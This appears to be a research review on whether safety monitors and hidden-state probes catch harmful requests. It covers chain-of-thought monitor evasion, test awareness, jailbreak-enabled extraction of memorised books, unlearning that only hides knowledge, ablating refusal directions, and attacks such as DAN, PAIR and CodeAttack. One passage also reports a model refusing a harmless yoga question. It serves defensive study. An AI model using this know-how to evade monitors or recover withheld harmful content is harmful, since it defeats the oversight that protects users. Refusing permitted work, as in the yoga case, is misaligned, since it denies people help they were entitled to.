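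Nobody can check these figures against what the model represented, so the researchers tested whether they moved in the expected direction. Adding a direction associated with being tested to the hidden states raised measured awareness in all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered measured awareness in all six. When they rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more like real requests, measured awareness fell or stayed the same in every one. These results are good evidence that the measure tracks test awareness, but not that the percentages are exact. In an evaluation where the model had a chance to blackmail an engineer, measured awareness was lower than the awareness expressed in the text, probably because 50 random tokens often missed the relevant passage.

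The descriptions also contain invented details. One included the name of a specific Korean chronicle when the text was only about Korean historical records in general. Broad themes and claims that recur over several tokens are more reliable. The method also takes a lot of compute because it generates hundreds of tokens for every hidden state. Anthropic considers it impractical to run on every token of a long transcript, so for now it is more useful for investigating a model than for filtering its traffic.

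### When the model needs the text

*CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) argues that unfaithful reasoning is systematic, and lists complex multistep reasoning among the conditions where it is most common. *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons et al., 2025) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Emmons and colleagues found that Gemini models often followed simple hints without saying so. The models followed complex hints little more often than expected by chance, and when they did, their written reasoning showed it. A model can copy a simple hint without writing about it, but it may need to write out the steps if it has to do a calculation to understand the hint.

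METR tested this idea with 131 clues of varying difficulty. To rule out lucky guesses, it used maths problems that had whole-number answers and that each model had failed to solve in ten attempts. It then looked at clues that the models could not decipher without written reasoning. In 21,272 runs, METR found three in which a model plausibly neither showed how it worked out the clue nor mentioned using it.

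This result depends on a relaxed definition of faithfulness. Suppose the clue is "7 + 8 × 2", and the model writes that it dreamt of multiplying 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23. The stated source of the calculation is false, but all the steps are visible, so METR counts the reasoning as faithful under the relaxed definition. Under a strict definition, which requires the reasoning to mention that the model used the clue, reasoning was often unfaithful even for complex clues. The relaxed definition is reasonable for a filter, which only has to detect a suspicious calculation.

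METR also built a detector from OpenAI's o3 model and gave it the problem and the reasoning but not the clue. It caught 99.3% of the runs that used a clue, and about 99% even when the clue was simple enough to use without written reasoning. It also flagged 3.8% of honest solutions, which METR says may be too many for some real uses. The test may have been easier than real monitoring, because METR instructed the models to use the clues and used different kinds of prompts for the honest runs.

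Dhoot and Hao (2026), in *CoT Monitoring Still Only Breaks on Simple Tasks*, repeated Emmons and colleagues' experiment on 11 models from six families. Simple hints made models silently give the hinted answer more often, with increases ranging from 3 percentage points for GPT-OSS 120B to 38 for GPT-5.5. With complex hints, the largest increase was 5 points. But what counts as complex depends on the model. Most of the models needed written reasoning to multiply large numbers, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 did not. As models improve, they can do more without writing it down, so the protection that Emmons and colleagues describe will cover fewer tasks.

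In further tests, Dhoot and Hao found that models usually wrote out their use of a hint even when they could have left it out. The concealment rate never exceeded 30% for any combination of model and task. Dhoot and Hao caution that models could stop doing this if developers trained them in ways that rewarded evading monitors.

METR accepts that simple behaviour, such as flattering the user, may not appear in the stated reasoning. Recognising a harmful request may be equally simple, since a model can start refusing at the first token of its reply. If so, a filter that checks only the stated reasoning could miss the judgement that determined whether the model answered.

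### From unfaithful reasoning to camouflage

Latent camouflage depends on a model's hidden states, not on what the model writes about itself, so unfaithful reasoning doesn't amount to latent camouflage. Turpin et al. and Chen et al. compared prompts, reasoning and answers, which can't show that any two hidden states are alike.

Researchers who read the hidden states often found information missing from the text, such as an answer the model had already reached or the reward for even numbers. This is a reason to add a reader of hidden states to a filter that reads only text. But these studies looked for answers, unfaithful reasoning and test awareness, not harmful requests, so they aren't evidence that such a reader will recognise harm.

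## What extraction shows about refusals and output filters

A model may have stored text that it leaves out of its replies. In an extraction study, researchers try to make the model produce such text and then check whether it comes from the training data. Finding a match shows that the model had stored the text, but finding none may only mean that the researchers used the wrong prompt.

### Memorised text in GPT-2

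Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, studied OpenAI's GPT-2, which was trained on 40 gigabytes of web text. They had the model generate a large amount of text, picked out 1,800 samples that might be copies and searched the web for each one. OpenAI then checked the samples against the training data and found that the model had memorised 604 of them. Many were news reports, log files or licences, but 32 contained contact details, half of them for private individuals.

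Some of this text appeared in only one training document. One such document repeated several web addresses different numbers of times. The largest GPT-2 model reproduced every address that occurred at least 33 times, while the smallest, given the same prompt, reproduced none.

How much stored information GPT-2 produced depended heavily on the prompt. It correctly produced the first 25 digits of pi when given only "3.14159", and the first 799 when given "pi is 3.14159". The stored information was the same both times, so the first result greatly understated how much GPT-2 had stored.

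### A chatbot that seemed to have memorised little

In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) tested gpt-3.5-turbo, a version of ChatGPT that, unlike GPT-2, had safety training. OpenAI hasn't published the model's training data, so the researchers compared its output with nine terabytes of public web text. They counted a passage as memorised if at least 50 tokens in a row matched exactly. News articles written after the web text was collected never shared more than 25 tokens in a row with it, apart from direct quotations, and the researchers doubled that number to be safe.

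Using a prompt that disrupted ChatGPT's chat behaviour, researchers extracted more than 10,000 different memorised texts for $200, the longest over 4,000 characters. ChatGPT had looked much safer with ordinary prompts, when only 0.02% of its output tokens belonged to copied passages, compared with at least 0.85% for a related model without the conversational training. The technique didn't work on the other production models they tried.

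They then took the 1,000 longest texts and gave ChatGPT each one without its last 50 tokens. ChatGPT had produced all of these texts before, but it completed only 3.5% exactly and another 4% almost exactly. The related model completed 75% of the 1,000 texts exactly.

The ordinary test missed more than 90% of the text that ChatGPT had certainly memorised. Nasr and colleagues think the likely cause is the training that made ChatGPT a well-behaved assistant. Some of these failures may not be refusals, because a chat model starts a new reply after the user's message instead of continuing the user's text. The researchers' estimate of the total memorised, hundreds of millions of 50-token passages, is much less certain than the 90% figure because they assume that ChatGPT resembles a smaller open model.

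### Whole books

Later studies recovered much longer texts. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, describe earlier work that obtained entire books, almost word for word, from Llama 3.1 70B, a model whose weights anyone can download. They tested whether the same was possible with four commercial models that had safeguards. For each book, they measured

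$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{m}{|B|}$$

where |*B*| is the number of words in the book and *m* is the number of words in matching passages. A passage counted only if it contained at least 100 matching words in the right order, so that a coincidence was very unlikely. These are the results for the first Harry Potter book:

| Model | Share recovered | Jailbreak needed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes |
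| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes |

These are the best single runs, with different settings for each model, so they don't show which model is safest. The researchers also chose mostly books that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised heavily. Even so, most of their experiments recovered 10% of a book or less. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, so its 4% reflects when it stopped, not how much of the book it had stored.

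### Why blocking exact copies gives weak protection

A company can also filter the model's output. The simplest kind of filter blocks a reply if it shares a long enough run of identical words with any text on a protected list. Suppose the protected text is "The museum opens at nine on weekdays and at ten on Sundays." A model might write, "On weekdays the museum opens at nine, and on Sundays at ten." The longest run the two sentences share is "the museum opens at nine", which is five words. A filter that looks for six identical words in a row lets the second sentence through, although it contains the same information.

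The developer could make the filter look for shorter runs, but these also occur by chance in unrelated texts, so false positives would rise. Requiring longer runs would reduce false positives but miss more copies with small changes. For example, if every 40th word differs from the original, 97.5% of the words still match, but a filter that looks for runs of 50 identical words would find none.

Models produce such near-copies without anyone asking for them. In Nasr and colleagues' test, just over half of ChatGPT's successful completions differed from the original by a few tokens. A filter that required all 50 tokens to match would have missed these.

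A better filter can allow for small differences. Ahmed and colleagues' measure joins matching runs when only a few words separate them. If a reply copies 60 words of a book, changes one word and then copies the next 50, an exact-copy rule with a 100-word minimum finds nothing, but their measure joins the two runs and counts 110 matching words. It would still miss a thorough paraphrase because it compares words rather than meanings.

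The filter also needs a list of everything it should block. Nasr and colleagues checked 494 of ChatGPT's outputs by hand with a search engine and found that 150 contained memorised text. They had identified only 70 by checking the outputs against their nine-terabyte collection. Near-copies, which the manual search accepted, may explain part of the difference, but much of the memorised text was probably missing from the collection.

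How much this matters depends on the filter's purpose. Copyright mostly protects the wording of a text, so a filter that blocks long copies is useful even if it lets paraphrases through. Dangerous instructions are still dangerous when paraphrased, so stopping them requires a filter that evaluates content, such as a classifier that is given the prompt and completion together.

### Harmful answers behind a refusal

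Models can withhold harmful content as well as memorised text. *Who's asking?* (Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) looked for such content inside models that had just refused to provide it, using 169 harmful requests that Llama 2 13B refused and 157 that Vicuna 13B refused. The researchers generated the first token of the reply from the state in one of the first five layers, instead of the last layer, and let the model continue from there. Three people rated each reply as safe, harmful or uninformative.

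Both models gave more harmful replies than before, especially Vicuna. They also gave more uninformative replies, because the text became less fluent. The exact proportions are uncertain because the raters often disagreed. Their agreement score was 0.324, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues conclude that harmful information is present in the early layers and that the safeguards act in later ones. The claim about safeguards is well supported, since skipping the later layers for just the first token often prevented the refusal. It is less certain that the early layers hold the harmful information, because the model may have worked out the details after the first token, when it was using all its layers as usual. The experiment shows that these models could still produce the content they had refused to give, but not that the first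 five layers already contained it.

### Unlearning that hides knowledge

If a refusal leaves the knowledge in place, developers may prefer to remove that knowledge. Unlearning is further training meant to make a model lose specific knowledge while keeping the rest. Developers usually test unlearning by asking the model about the subject it was meant to forget, but this can't distinguish a model that has lost an answer from one that no longer gives it.

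*Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) tests four unlearning methods on a benchmark of facts about invented authors. Prompts designed to recover the facts succeeded in 87.5% of attempts on the original model. After unlearning, they still succeeded in 72.8% to 84.3% of attempts on average, depending on the method, a drop of 3 to 15 percentage points.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, a study from Anthropic's Fellows Program, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked inside models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. They conclude that most of the methods they tested appear to hide this knowledge rather than remove it. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports the detailed figures in *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026).

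The researchers tested the models in two ways on 1,987 multiple-choice questions. In the usual test, the model picks A, B, C or D, and some of the unlearned models scored close to 25%, the score expected from guessing. In the second test, the researchers removed the letters and compared the probabilities the model gave to the full text of each answer. For example, a model might pick the wrong letter for the capital of Australia but still give "Canberra" a higher probability than "Sydney". According to 凤凰网, 14 of the 23 unlearned models still ranked the right answer first for most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

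The other nine models may not have lost the knowledge. The methods that looked most successful in the usual test seemed to work by disrupting the model's internal computation when the text was about cybersecurity. With other methods, the right answer seemed to form in the middle layers before changes near the output suppressed it.

According to 凤凰网, the researchers found that two unlearning methods had shifted the model's hidden states in one main direction when it read cybersecurity questions. When they removed that shift, the share of questions for which the model ranked the right answer first rose from 32–47% to 72–84%. This is strong evidence that the answers were still in the model, because removing a single direction could hardly supply the answers to hundreds of questions.

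In some models, the researchers also reset a few dozen neurons, out of about 460,000, to their values before unlearning. Some of the suppressed answers then ranked first again. This evidence is a little weaker, because the old values might themselves bring back some of the knowledge.

An earlier experiment by Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger, which 凤凰网 also describes, avoids that problem. They retrained models on some of the facts that unlearning was meant to remove, then tested them on others that nobody could infer from the first set. Accuracy on those returned to 88% of its level before unlearning. The retraining hadn't taught the models these facts, so the models must have kept them despite the unlearning.

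Some methods may still remove part of the knowledge. A 2024 forum post, *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, found that RMU mostly worked by flooding the hidden states with meaningless signals whenever a hazardous subject came up. Removing these signals made the model coherent again and restored much of its hazardous knowledge. RMU may have erased the rest, or removing the signals may not have fully undone its effects.

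### Withheld knowledge and camouflaged text

Shone and Dunlap also tested whether reading a model's internals helps to uncover hidden behaviour. They used 58 models that researchers had trained to have hidden behaviours, such as hinting at a secret word but never saying it. As 凤凰网 reports, an automated auditor based on Claude Opus 5.5 identified the hidden behaviour in 40% of its attempts when it could see only the models' output. When it could also push each model along the main directions that training had changed, it succeeded in 61%, and readings from individual neurons raised this to 75%.

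Withheld knowledge is nearly the reverse of latent camouflage, because the model's text is safe but the model still holds harmful knowledge. Evidence of withheld knowledge therefore doesn't show that camouflage occurs, and the auditing result even gives some reason to expect that reading the model's internal states will help.

Extracting memorised text doesn't establish adversarial camouflage either. A page from a novel is usually harmless in itself, even if the company has no right to reproduce it. A probe trained to recognise dangerous requests should give that page a low score. The model's hidden states would look safe because the text is safe, and the filter would need training on a different task to catch it.

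The studies of commercial models could not have measured camouflage, because the researchers could see only the models' output text. A direct test would need a model whose hidden states researchers can inspect. They would save those states during successful extractions of harmful information and during plainly worded requests for the same information. They would then run the same filter on both sets, with its threshold fixed at a low false-positive rate. If the filter caught far fewer of the successful extractions than of the plain requests, the extractions' hidden states would be camouflaged for that filter. None of the extraction or unlearning studies described here made this comparison.

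## What jailbreaks change inside the model

When a model's weights are public, researchers can run a harmful request with and without a jailbreak and compare the hidden states. Most studies reduce each state to one or two readings, each measuring how far the state lies along a chosen direction. A jailbreak is camouflaged on a reading if the jailbroken request has about the same value as a harmless request.

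### How to compute a refusal direction

A refusal direction is the difference between two averages. Researchers run refused and answered requests through the model, save the hidden state at one token and one layer for each, and subtract one average from the other:

$$r = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{x \in R} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{x \in A} h(x)$$

*R* is the set of refused requests, *A* is the set of answered ones, and *h(x)* is the hidden state for request *x*. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) still uses this formula.

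Suppose each hidden state has only two numbers. Two refused requests have the states (4, 1) and (6, 3), which average (5, 2). Two answered requests have the states (0, 0) and (2, −2), which average (1, −1). Subtracting the answered average from the refused average gives (4, 3), and dividing that by its length of 5 gives (0.8, 0.6). These two numbers work like the weights of a linear probe. The refused average has a reading of 0.8 × 5 + 0.6 × 2 = 5.2, and the answered average has a reading of 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × (−1) = 0.2. A new request with the state (3, 1) has a reading of 3.0, slightly closer to that of the refused average.

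Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, used 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests instead. They computed a direction at every layer and every template token after the request, then kept the one that affected refusal most while changing other behaviour least. Chat models refuse nearly all plainly harmful requests and answer nearly all harmless ones, so the two groups nearly match the refused and answered requests. Because of this overlap, the direction might represent harm rather than refusal, as Arditi and colleagues acknowledge.

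"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" reports experiments that changed a refusal-related direction in the hidden states of 13 open models, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Removing the direction made the models answer many harmful requests that they would normally refuse, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous. These experiments show that the direction affects what the models do, whereas a probe's accuracy can only show that hidden states contain information about refusal.

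### Refusal has more than one direction

A direction computed from averages may include other differences between the two groups. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) instead trained directions to control refusal while leaving harmless answers unchanged. In Gemma 2 2B, removing the averaged direction lowered the score on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, from 55.8 to 47.8. Removing a trained direction lowered it only to 51.4, so the averaged direction seems to include something besides refusal.

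They also found sets of up to five perpendicular directions that affected refusal when combined using any non-negative weights. The effect became less reliable as they added directions, especially in small models.

Perpendicular directions aren't necessarily independent, because later layers can combine them. When Wollschläger and colleagues removed one direction, the reading along another often fell in later layers, so they looked for directions that didn't affect each other in this way and found several. In Gemma 2 2B, removing four or more of these together disabled refusal more often than removing the averaged direction.

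A filter that reads only the averaged direction could therefore miss changes in the others. Text in a prompt can cause such changes. Wollschläger and colleagues found text that lowered the reading along one of the independent directions, and 36% of the prompts containing it led to harmful answers.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals because a request is unsafe, unclear or beyond the model's ability. The directions differed, although those for safety-related refusals were closer to one another. Yet adding any of them had a similar overall effect, increasing both refusals of harmful requests and unnecessary refusals of harmless ones. One direction can thus change a model's behaviour without capturing everything the model computes about refusal.

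### Separating harm from refusal

Researchers can't tell from plain requests whether a direction represents harm or refusal, because the two nearly always occur together. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) therefore studied harmful requests that a model answered and harmless requests that it refused. They compared the hidden states for these mistakes with two clusters, one for refused harmful requests and one for answered harmless requests.

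At the last instruction token, the mistakes were closer to the cluster that matched their content, so a harmful request was near other harmful requests even if the model had answered it. At the last template token, they were closer to the cluster that matched the model's behaviour. Zhao and colleagues therefore computed a harmfulness direction at the last instruction token by subtracting the average for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones. In Llama 2, the cosine between this direction and the refusal direction was about 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.

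Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction made models refuse harmless requests, so refusal rates alone couldn't distinguish the two directions' effects. Zhao and colleagues told the model that a user wanted to make a cake, and asked it to answer "Certainly" or "No" to whether this could cause harm. The model answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed its answer to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction did not. When the user's request was harmful, adding the refusal direction changed a correct "Certainly" to "No". This suggests that the refusal direction promotes words of refusal, even when they give the wrong answer about harm.

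A reader commenting on Zhao and colleagues' forum post objected that answering "No" to a question is not the same as declining to answer it. Zhao and colleagues agreed that what they had measured might be shallower than a true refusal. They said they named the "refusal direction" for what it does, and left open whether models also represent the idea of declining.

Mishra and colleagues tested the separation on 15 models, using requests that one model in a pair refused and the other answered. A score that is the same for both models can't show which one refused. Their measure is zero if all models share the same score, and it rises the more closely each model's score follows its own decisions. It was 0.04 at the last instruction token and 0.23 at the last template token, compared with about 0.45 for each model's own probability of starting its reply with a refusal. This is good evidence that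 the score at the end of the request is mostly independent of the model's refusal decision.

The layer matters as well. Mishra and colleagues found that in the first 40% of layers, even the last template token showed almost no link to the model's decision. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the angle between the harmfulness and refusal directions. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two directions were most similar around layer 12 and differed most in layers 20 to 28. How clearly the directions separated also varied across the five model families tested.

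The harmfulness reading can also depend on how a request ends. If most harmful examples end in a full stop and most harmless ones in a question mark, the difference between the averages will partly reflect punctuation. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that the final token of the request explained the harmfulness readings in 71 of 75 training runs. Models trained on the same data still had correlated readings after the researchers corrected for the final token, so punctuation is probably not the whole explanation. Still, a low reading can have causes unrelated to harm.

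### Four requests on two axes

The two readings place every request on a plane. In this invented example, the average harmless request scores 0 on each axis and the average plainly harmful request scores 1. A filter on either reading flags scores above 0.5.

| Request | Harmfulness, at the last instruction token | Refusal, at the last template token | Flagged by |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plainly worded harmful request | 0.9 | 0.9 | Both filters |
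| "How long should I boil an egg?" | 0.1 | 0.1 | Neither |
| A jailbreak that lowers only refusal | 0.8 | 0.2 | The harmfulness filter |
| A jailbreak that lowers both | 0.2 | 0.1 | Neither |

Only the last jailbreak is camouflaged on both readings. A harmfulness threshold of 0.15 would catch it, but would also flag any harmless request that scored slightly higher than the egg question. Another probe might still separate this jailbreak from harmless requests.

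A successful jailbreak normally has to make refusal unlikely in the last layer at the last template token, where the reply begins. A low refusal reading there is therefore unsurprising, even when the output is harmful. Success does not similarly require a lower harmfulness reading, so we have to measure whether jailbreaks lower it.

### Lower readings in successful jailbreaks

Arditi and colleagues examined one jailbreak in Qwen 1.8B, a meaningless-looking string that stopped the model from refusing. They ran each of 128 harmful requests alone, with this string added, and with random text of the same length added. The refusal reading was high for the plain requests and for those with random text, but the jailbreak lowered it to about the level of harmless requests. The random text shows that adding just any text doesn't have this effect. With the jailbreak, the parts of the model that contributed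 most to the refusal direction also shifted their attention from the request to the added string. But the experiment covered only one model and one string, and didn't measure harmfulness separately.

Zhao and colleagues measured both readings for several kinds of jailbreak. The refusal reading was low overall, while the harmfulness reading stayed high for some kinds. The measurements support the claim in their conference slides that models internally identify jailbreak prompts as harmful, but only for those kinds.

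In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024) covered a wider range, trying 25 types of jailbreak on 352 harmful requests in four chat models and studying the types that worked well. To compute a harmfulness direction, they had ChatGPT rewrite each harmful request as a harmless one that kept most of the same words. This made the direction less likely to reflect only differences in vocabulary.

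In most of the models, successful jailbreaks had clearly lower harmfulness readings at the end of the instruction than the same requests without a jailbreak. The drop was largest in Vicuna 13B and much smaller in MPT 7B. Jailbreak types with larger drops did not consistently succeed more often. In Vicuna 13B, a poetry-based type had one of the two largest drops but worked on only 33% of requests, while a persona-based type had a smaller drop and worked on 97%. Another persona-based type also worked on 97% of requests in Qwen1.5 14B, with a relatively small drop.

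A lower harmfulness reading is therefore probably not the only reason jailbreaks work. Ball and colleagues suggest that a model may represent a request as harmful but still fail to refuse it, or that its training to follow instructions may outweigh its training to refuse.

The drop is also hard to interpret because the averages include only successful jailbreaks, and failed ones might lower the reading just as much. Ball and colleagues also read the hidden state at the marker that ends the instruction, where Arditi and colleagues had found signs of the refusal decision, so the reading may reflect refusal as well as harm. When Ball and colleagues averaged over all tokens instead, they reached similar conclusions, but the drops were smaller in every model except MPT 7B.

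Ball and colleagues also calculated the average change that each type of jailbreak made to the hidden states. These changes pointed in similar directions, even for types with little obvious in common. Subtracting any one of them stopped most of the jailbreaks that had previously worked, including those of other types. On average, at most 14% still worked, compared with 57% to 71% after a random change of the same size. A jailbreak can therefore look less harmful along one direction and still be distinctive along another.

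### Three attacks with different readings

Chua and colleagues took both readings for three known attacks at layer 27 of Llama-3.1-8B's 32 layers. They computed the directions from 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts, then measured successful jailbreaks.

| Attack | Harmfulness reading of the prompt | Refusal reading of the prompt | Early part of the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAN, which uses a persona | High | Low | Close to ordinary harmful text |
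| PAIR, which rewords the request | Lower than for harmless prompts | High | Close to ordinary harmful text |
| CodeAttack, which presents the request as code | Close to harmless prompts | Close to harmless prompts | Separate from harmless text, but with weaker readings than harmful text |

DAN is like the jailbreak in the example that lowers only refusal, and CodeAttack is like the one that lowers both refusal and harmfulness. CodeAttack's harmfulness reading stayed near zero in every layer, so its camouflage doesn't depend on the choice of layer 27.

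PAIR is harder to explain. Chua and colleagues suggest that its reworded requests resemble educational or safety-related text, which would account for the low harmfulness reading but not for why the model answered while the refusal reading stayed high. Layers after 27 may have changed the outcome. Refusal may also depend on other directions, as Wollschläger and colleagues' results suggest. A filter on the refusal reading might still have caught these prompts.

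In Qwen-2.5-7B, CodeAttack again overlapped with harmless prompts. Chua and colleagues describe PAIR's readings in that model inconsistently, as both moderate to high on both axes and negative for harmfulness. CodeAttack is therefore the only one of the three attacks they clearly found camouflaged on both axes in both models.

Despite this camouflage, CodeAttack was less successful than PAIR. A language model rated how far each reply fulfilled the harmful request, and Chua and colleagues converted the average rating to a scale from 0 to 1. CodeAttack scored 0.35 in Llama and 0.42 in Qwen, while PAIR scored 0.47 and 0.75. Like Ball and colleagues' results, these scores suggest that an attack's success is a poor guide to how well it is camouflaged.

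### What the reply gives away

A jailbreak can disguise a request, but a useful harmful answer must still contain the harmful information in some form. Chua and colleagues therefore computed a second pair of directions from the first 32 tokens of harmless answers, refusals, and harmful answers that they obtained by removing the model's refusal direction. The new harmfulness direction runs from the average harmless answer to the average harmful one, and the new refusal direction runs from the average harmful answer to the average refusal.

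On these readings, replies to DAN and PAIR clustered with ordinary harmful text in both models. So in Llama, harm that did not show in the reading of PAIR's prompts showed soon after the reply began. Chua and colleagues conclude that the model recognises harmful content as it generates it. A simpler explanation is that the reading reflects the words already in the reply, whether or not the model recognises them as harmful. A filter can use the reading under either explanation, and 32 tokens is early enough to stop a long answer before most of it appears.

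The evidence on CodeAttack is less clear. Chua and colleagues first say that its replies form a separate group with moderate readings in both models. Later in the paper, they say that CodeAttack stays clustered with harmless text in the reply as well, and they list it among the attacks that the model treats as fully benign. Their measurements across layers support the first description, at least for harmfulness, because CodeAttack replies had a moderate but visible harmfulness reading in Llama's middle layers.

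Chua and colleagues suggest including disguised requests of this kind when computing the directions. That could help if the readings are weak because of the choice of examples, since directions computed from ordinary prose may fit code badly. It would not help if the model doesn't represent the harm in a form that such a direction can capture.

The measurements also make harm in the reply look easier to detect than it would be for a filter in use. Chua and colleagues plotted each kind of reply at the token where its signal was strongest, because different attacks revealed harm at different points. A real filter wouldn't know which token to choose, so it would have to check many, which would raise its false-positive rate. Chua and colleagues also report how groups of replies were positioned, rather than what share a filter would catch at a fixed false-positive rate.

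### Jailbreaks that use images

In models that accept images as well as text, some jailbreaks do not look safe inside the model. Adding an image can lead such a model to answer a harmful request that it would refuse as text alone. Earlier studies concluded that images make it harder for the model to tell harmful inputs from harmless ones. But those studies moved the harmful part of the input from the text to the image, so the change in wording could have caused the result.

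In *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) kept the harmful wording in the text. They compared three models' hidden states at the last token and found that harmless inputs, refused harmful inputs and successful jailbreaks formed three separate groups. The main direction of variation separated harmless inputs from all harmful ones, and the next separated refused inputs from jailbreaks. Linear probes distinguished the three groups almost perfectly in the middle and later layers. Many of the harmful replies also contained safety warnings, which suggests that the model had detected the risk.

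Wei and colleagues then computed a jailbreak direction, from the average refused input to the average jailbreak, and measured how far each image moved the hidden state along it. Images in successful jailbreaks moved it much further than images in refused inputs, and images in harmless inputs hardly moved it. Shifting the hidden state along this direction turned 68% to 80% of refused requests into successful jailbreaks.

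Removing the movement had the opposite effect. In one test on LLaVA-1.5-7B, the attack success rate fell from 77.3% to 12.2%, while the model's score on a general test of image understanding fell only from 32.1 to 31.6. The direction therefore affects behaviour as well as predicting it. The method doesn't protect against text-only jailbreaks, because it compares the hidden state with and without the image.

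This result is compatible with CodeAttack's camouflage. Wei and colleagues left the harmful wording in plain view, whereas CodeAttack disguised the request, so it isn't surprising that the hidden states in their study still differed from those of harmless inputs. A jailbreak that only weakens refusal can work without hiding the harm, so a detector that looks for harmfulness in the hidden states can still find it.

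Wei and colleagues also measured the movement for inputs in which only the image conveyed the harm, and jailbreaks again moved further than refused inputs. In a separate test, the position of the hidden states along the jailbreak direction distinguished jailbreaks from refused inputs with an AUROC above 0.85 in the middle and later layers. Both kinds of input were harmful, so this result doesn't show how well the direction separates jailbreaks from harmless inputs. The movement stayed near zero for harmless inputs, but these came from general benchmarks, such as one of school science questions, and may also have differed from the harmful inputs in subject and style.

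### Where camouflage occurs

Jailbreaks often make the refusal reading at the last template token look safe, but this is only weak evidence that the model has failed to detect the harm. For DAN and some of the jailbreaks that Zhao and colleagues tested, the harmfulness reading at the last instruction token stayed high. A filter that reads harm at that token might therefore catch requests that the model fails to refuse.

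Camouflage on both readings is real, but the evidence for it is much narrower. The clearest case is CodeAttack, which Chua and colleagues measured in two fairly small models using directions computed from ordinary requests. Nobody has shown that its prompts would also evade a probe trained on disguised requests.

Reading the reply is the best protection against a jailbreak that conceals only the request. Llama's replies to PAIR prompts looked like ordinary harmful text, even though the prompts had lower harmfulness readings than harmless prompts. Reading the reply helps less if the reply is disguised too, but how much less is uncertain because the descriptions of CodeAttack conflict.

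## When milder wording hides the same request from model and filter

CodeAttack disguises a request by turning it into code. Softer wording is a much smaller change, but it can also lead a model to answer a harmful request and filters to miss it. Karne measured both effects on the same requests, so we can count how many of the harmful requests a model would answer are caught by a filter. This count is useful because a filter adds little by flagging requests the model would refuse anyway.

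### One request in three wordings

Karne took 647 harmful requests from three public test sets and prepared three versions of each, which differ in how openly they state their aim. A harmless request could have these versions:

- **Blunt:** "Tell me how to make the shop give me my money back for this useless kettle."
- **Direct:** "How do I get a refund for a kettle?"
- **Indirect:** "What do people usually do when a new kettle stops working?"

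The original request was one version, and Claude Opus 5 wrote the other two. Two Claude models then checked that all three asked for the same thing and differed clearly in explicitness. Two people also checked 100 sets and judged the intent to be the same in 97% and 100% of them. They picked the indirect version as the least explicit in 88% and 83%, but put all three versions in the intended order in only 38% and 33%, mostly because they ranked the direct version as more explicit than the blunt one. Comparisons with the indirect version are therefore the most reliable.

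Karne sent every version to Google's Gemma-4-31B eight times and counted a request as answered if at least one reply gave the harmful help. The model answered 12 of the 647 requests when they were blunt, 71 when they were direct and 340 when they were indirect. For 344 requests, it refused the blunt version all eight times but answered a milder one. Because one harmful reply in eight was enough to count, a user who tried each request only once would usually get fewer answers.

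In most cases, the answers to the milder wording still provided what the original request asked for. Karne tested this because an indirect request might ask for less, in which case the model would be right to answer it. Two automated graders compared the answers with the original request, and both rated at least one answer as harmful for 297 of the 344 requests (86%). Two people rated about 200 of the answers in the same way and found nearly all of them harmful.

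### What the filters missed

Karne tested four text filters and three filters that read Gemma's hidden states. Two of these three are probes, and the third, Latent Guard, is based on the harmfulness reading that Zhao and colleagues take at the last instruction token. Each filter's threshold let it flag 1% of harmless prompts. The first three columns of figures are for the indirect versions. The last column shows how many of the 344 requests a filter missed in a wording the model answered.

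| Filter | AUROC | Refused requests caught | Answered requests caught | Missed, out of 344 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (text) | 0.70 | 26% | 4% | 321 |
| Qwen3Guard (text) | 0.85 | 55% | 26% | 245 |
| WildGuard (text) | 0.96 | 63% | 47% | 177 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (text) | 0.86 | 63% | 55% | 153 |
| Linear probe | 0.91 | 67% | 21% | 270 |
| Attention probe | 0.92 | 71% | 22% | 259 |
| Latent Guard | 0.83 | 66% | 24% | 261 |

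Every filter caught refused requests more often than answered ones, by a factor of 1.1 to 6.4. Llama Guard 3 flagged 15% of the requests when they were worded indirectly and 94% of the same requests when they were worded bluntly, so it can evidently recognise most of the harm when the wording is plain.

The title of Karne's paper, *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, describes some of these filters better than others. When the wording was direct, gpt-oss-safeguard caught refused requests twice as often as answered ones, but the difference was small on indirect requests. All such ratios at the blunt level are uncertain because the model answered only 12 requests there.

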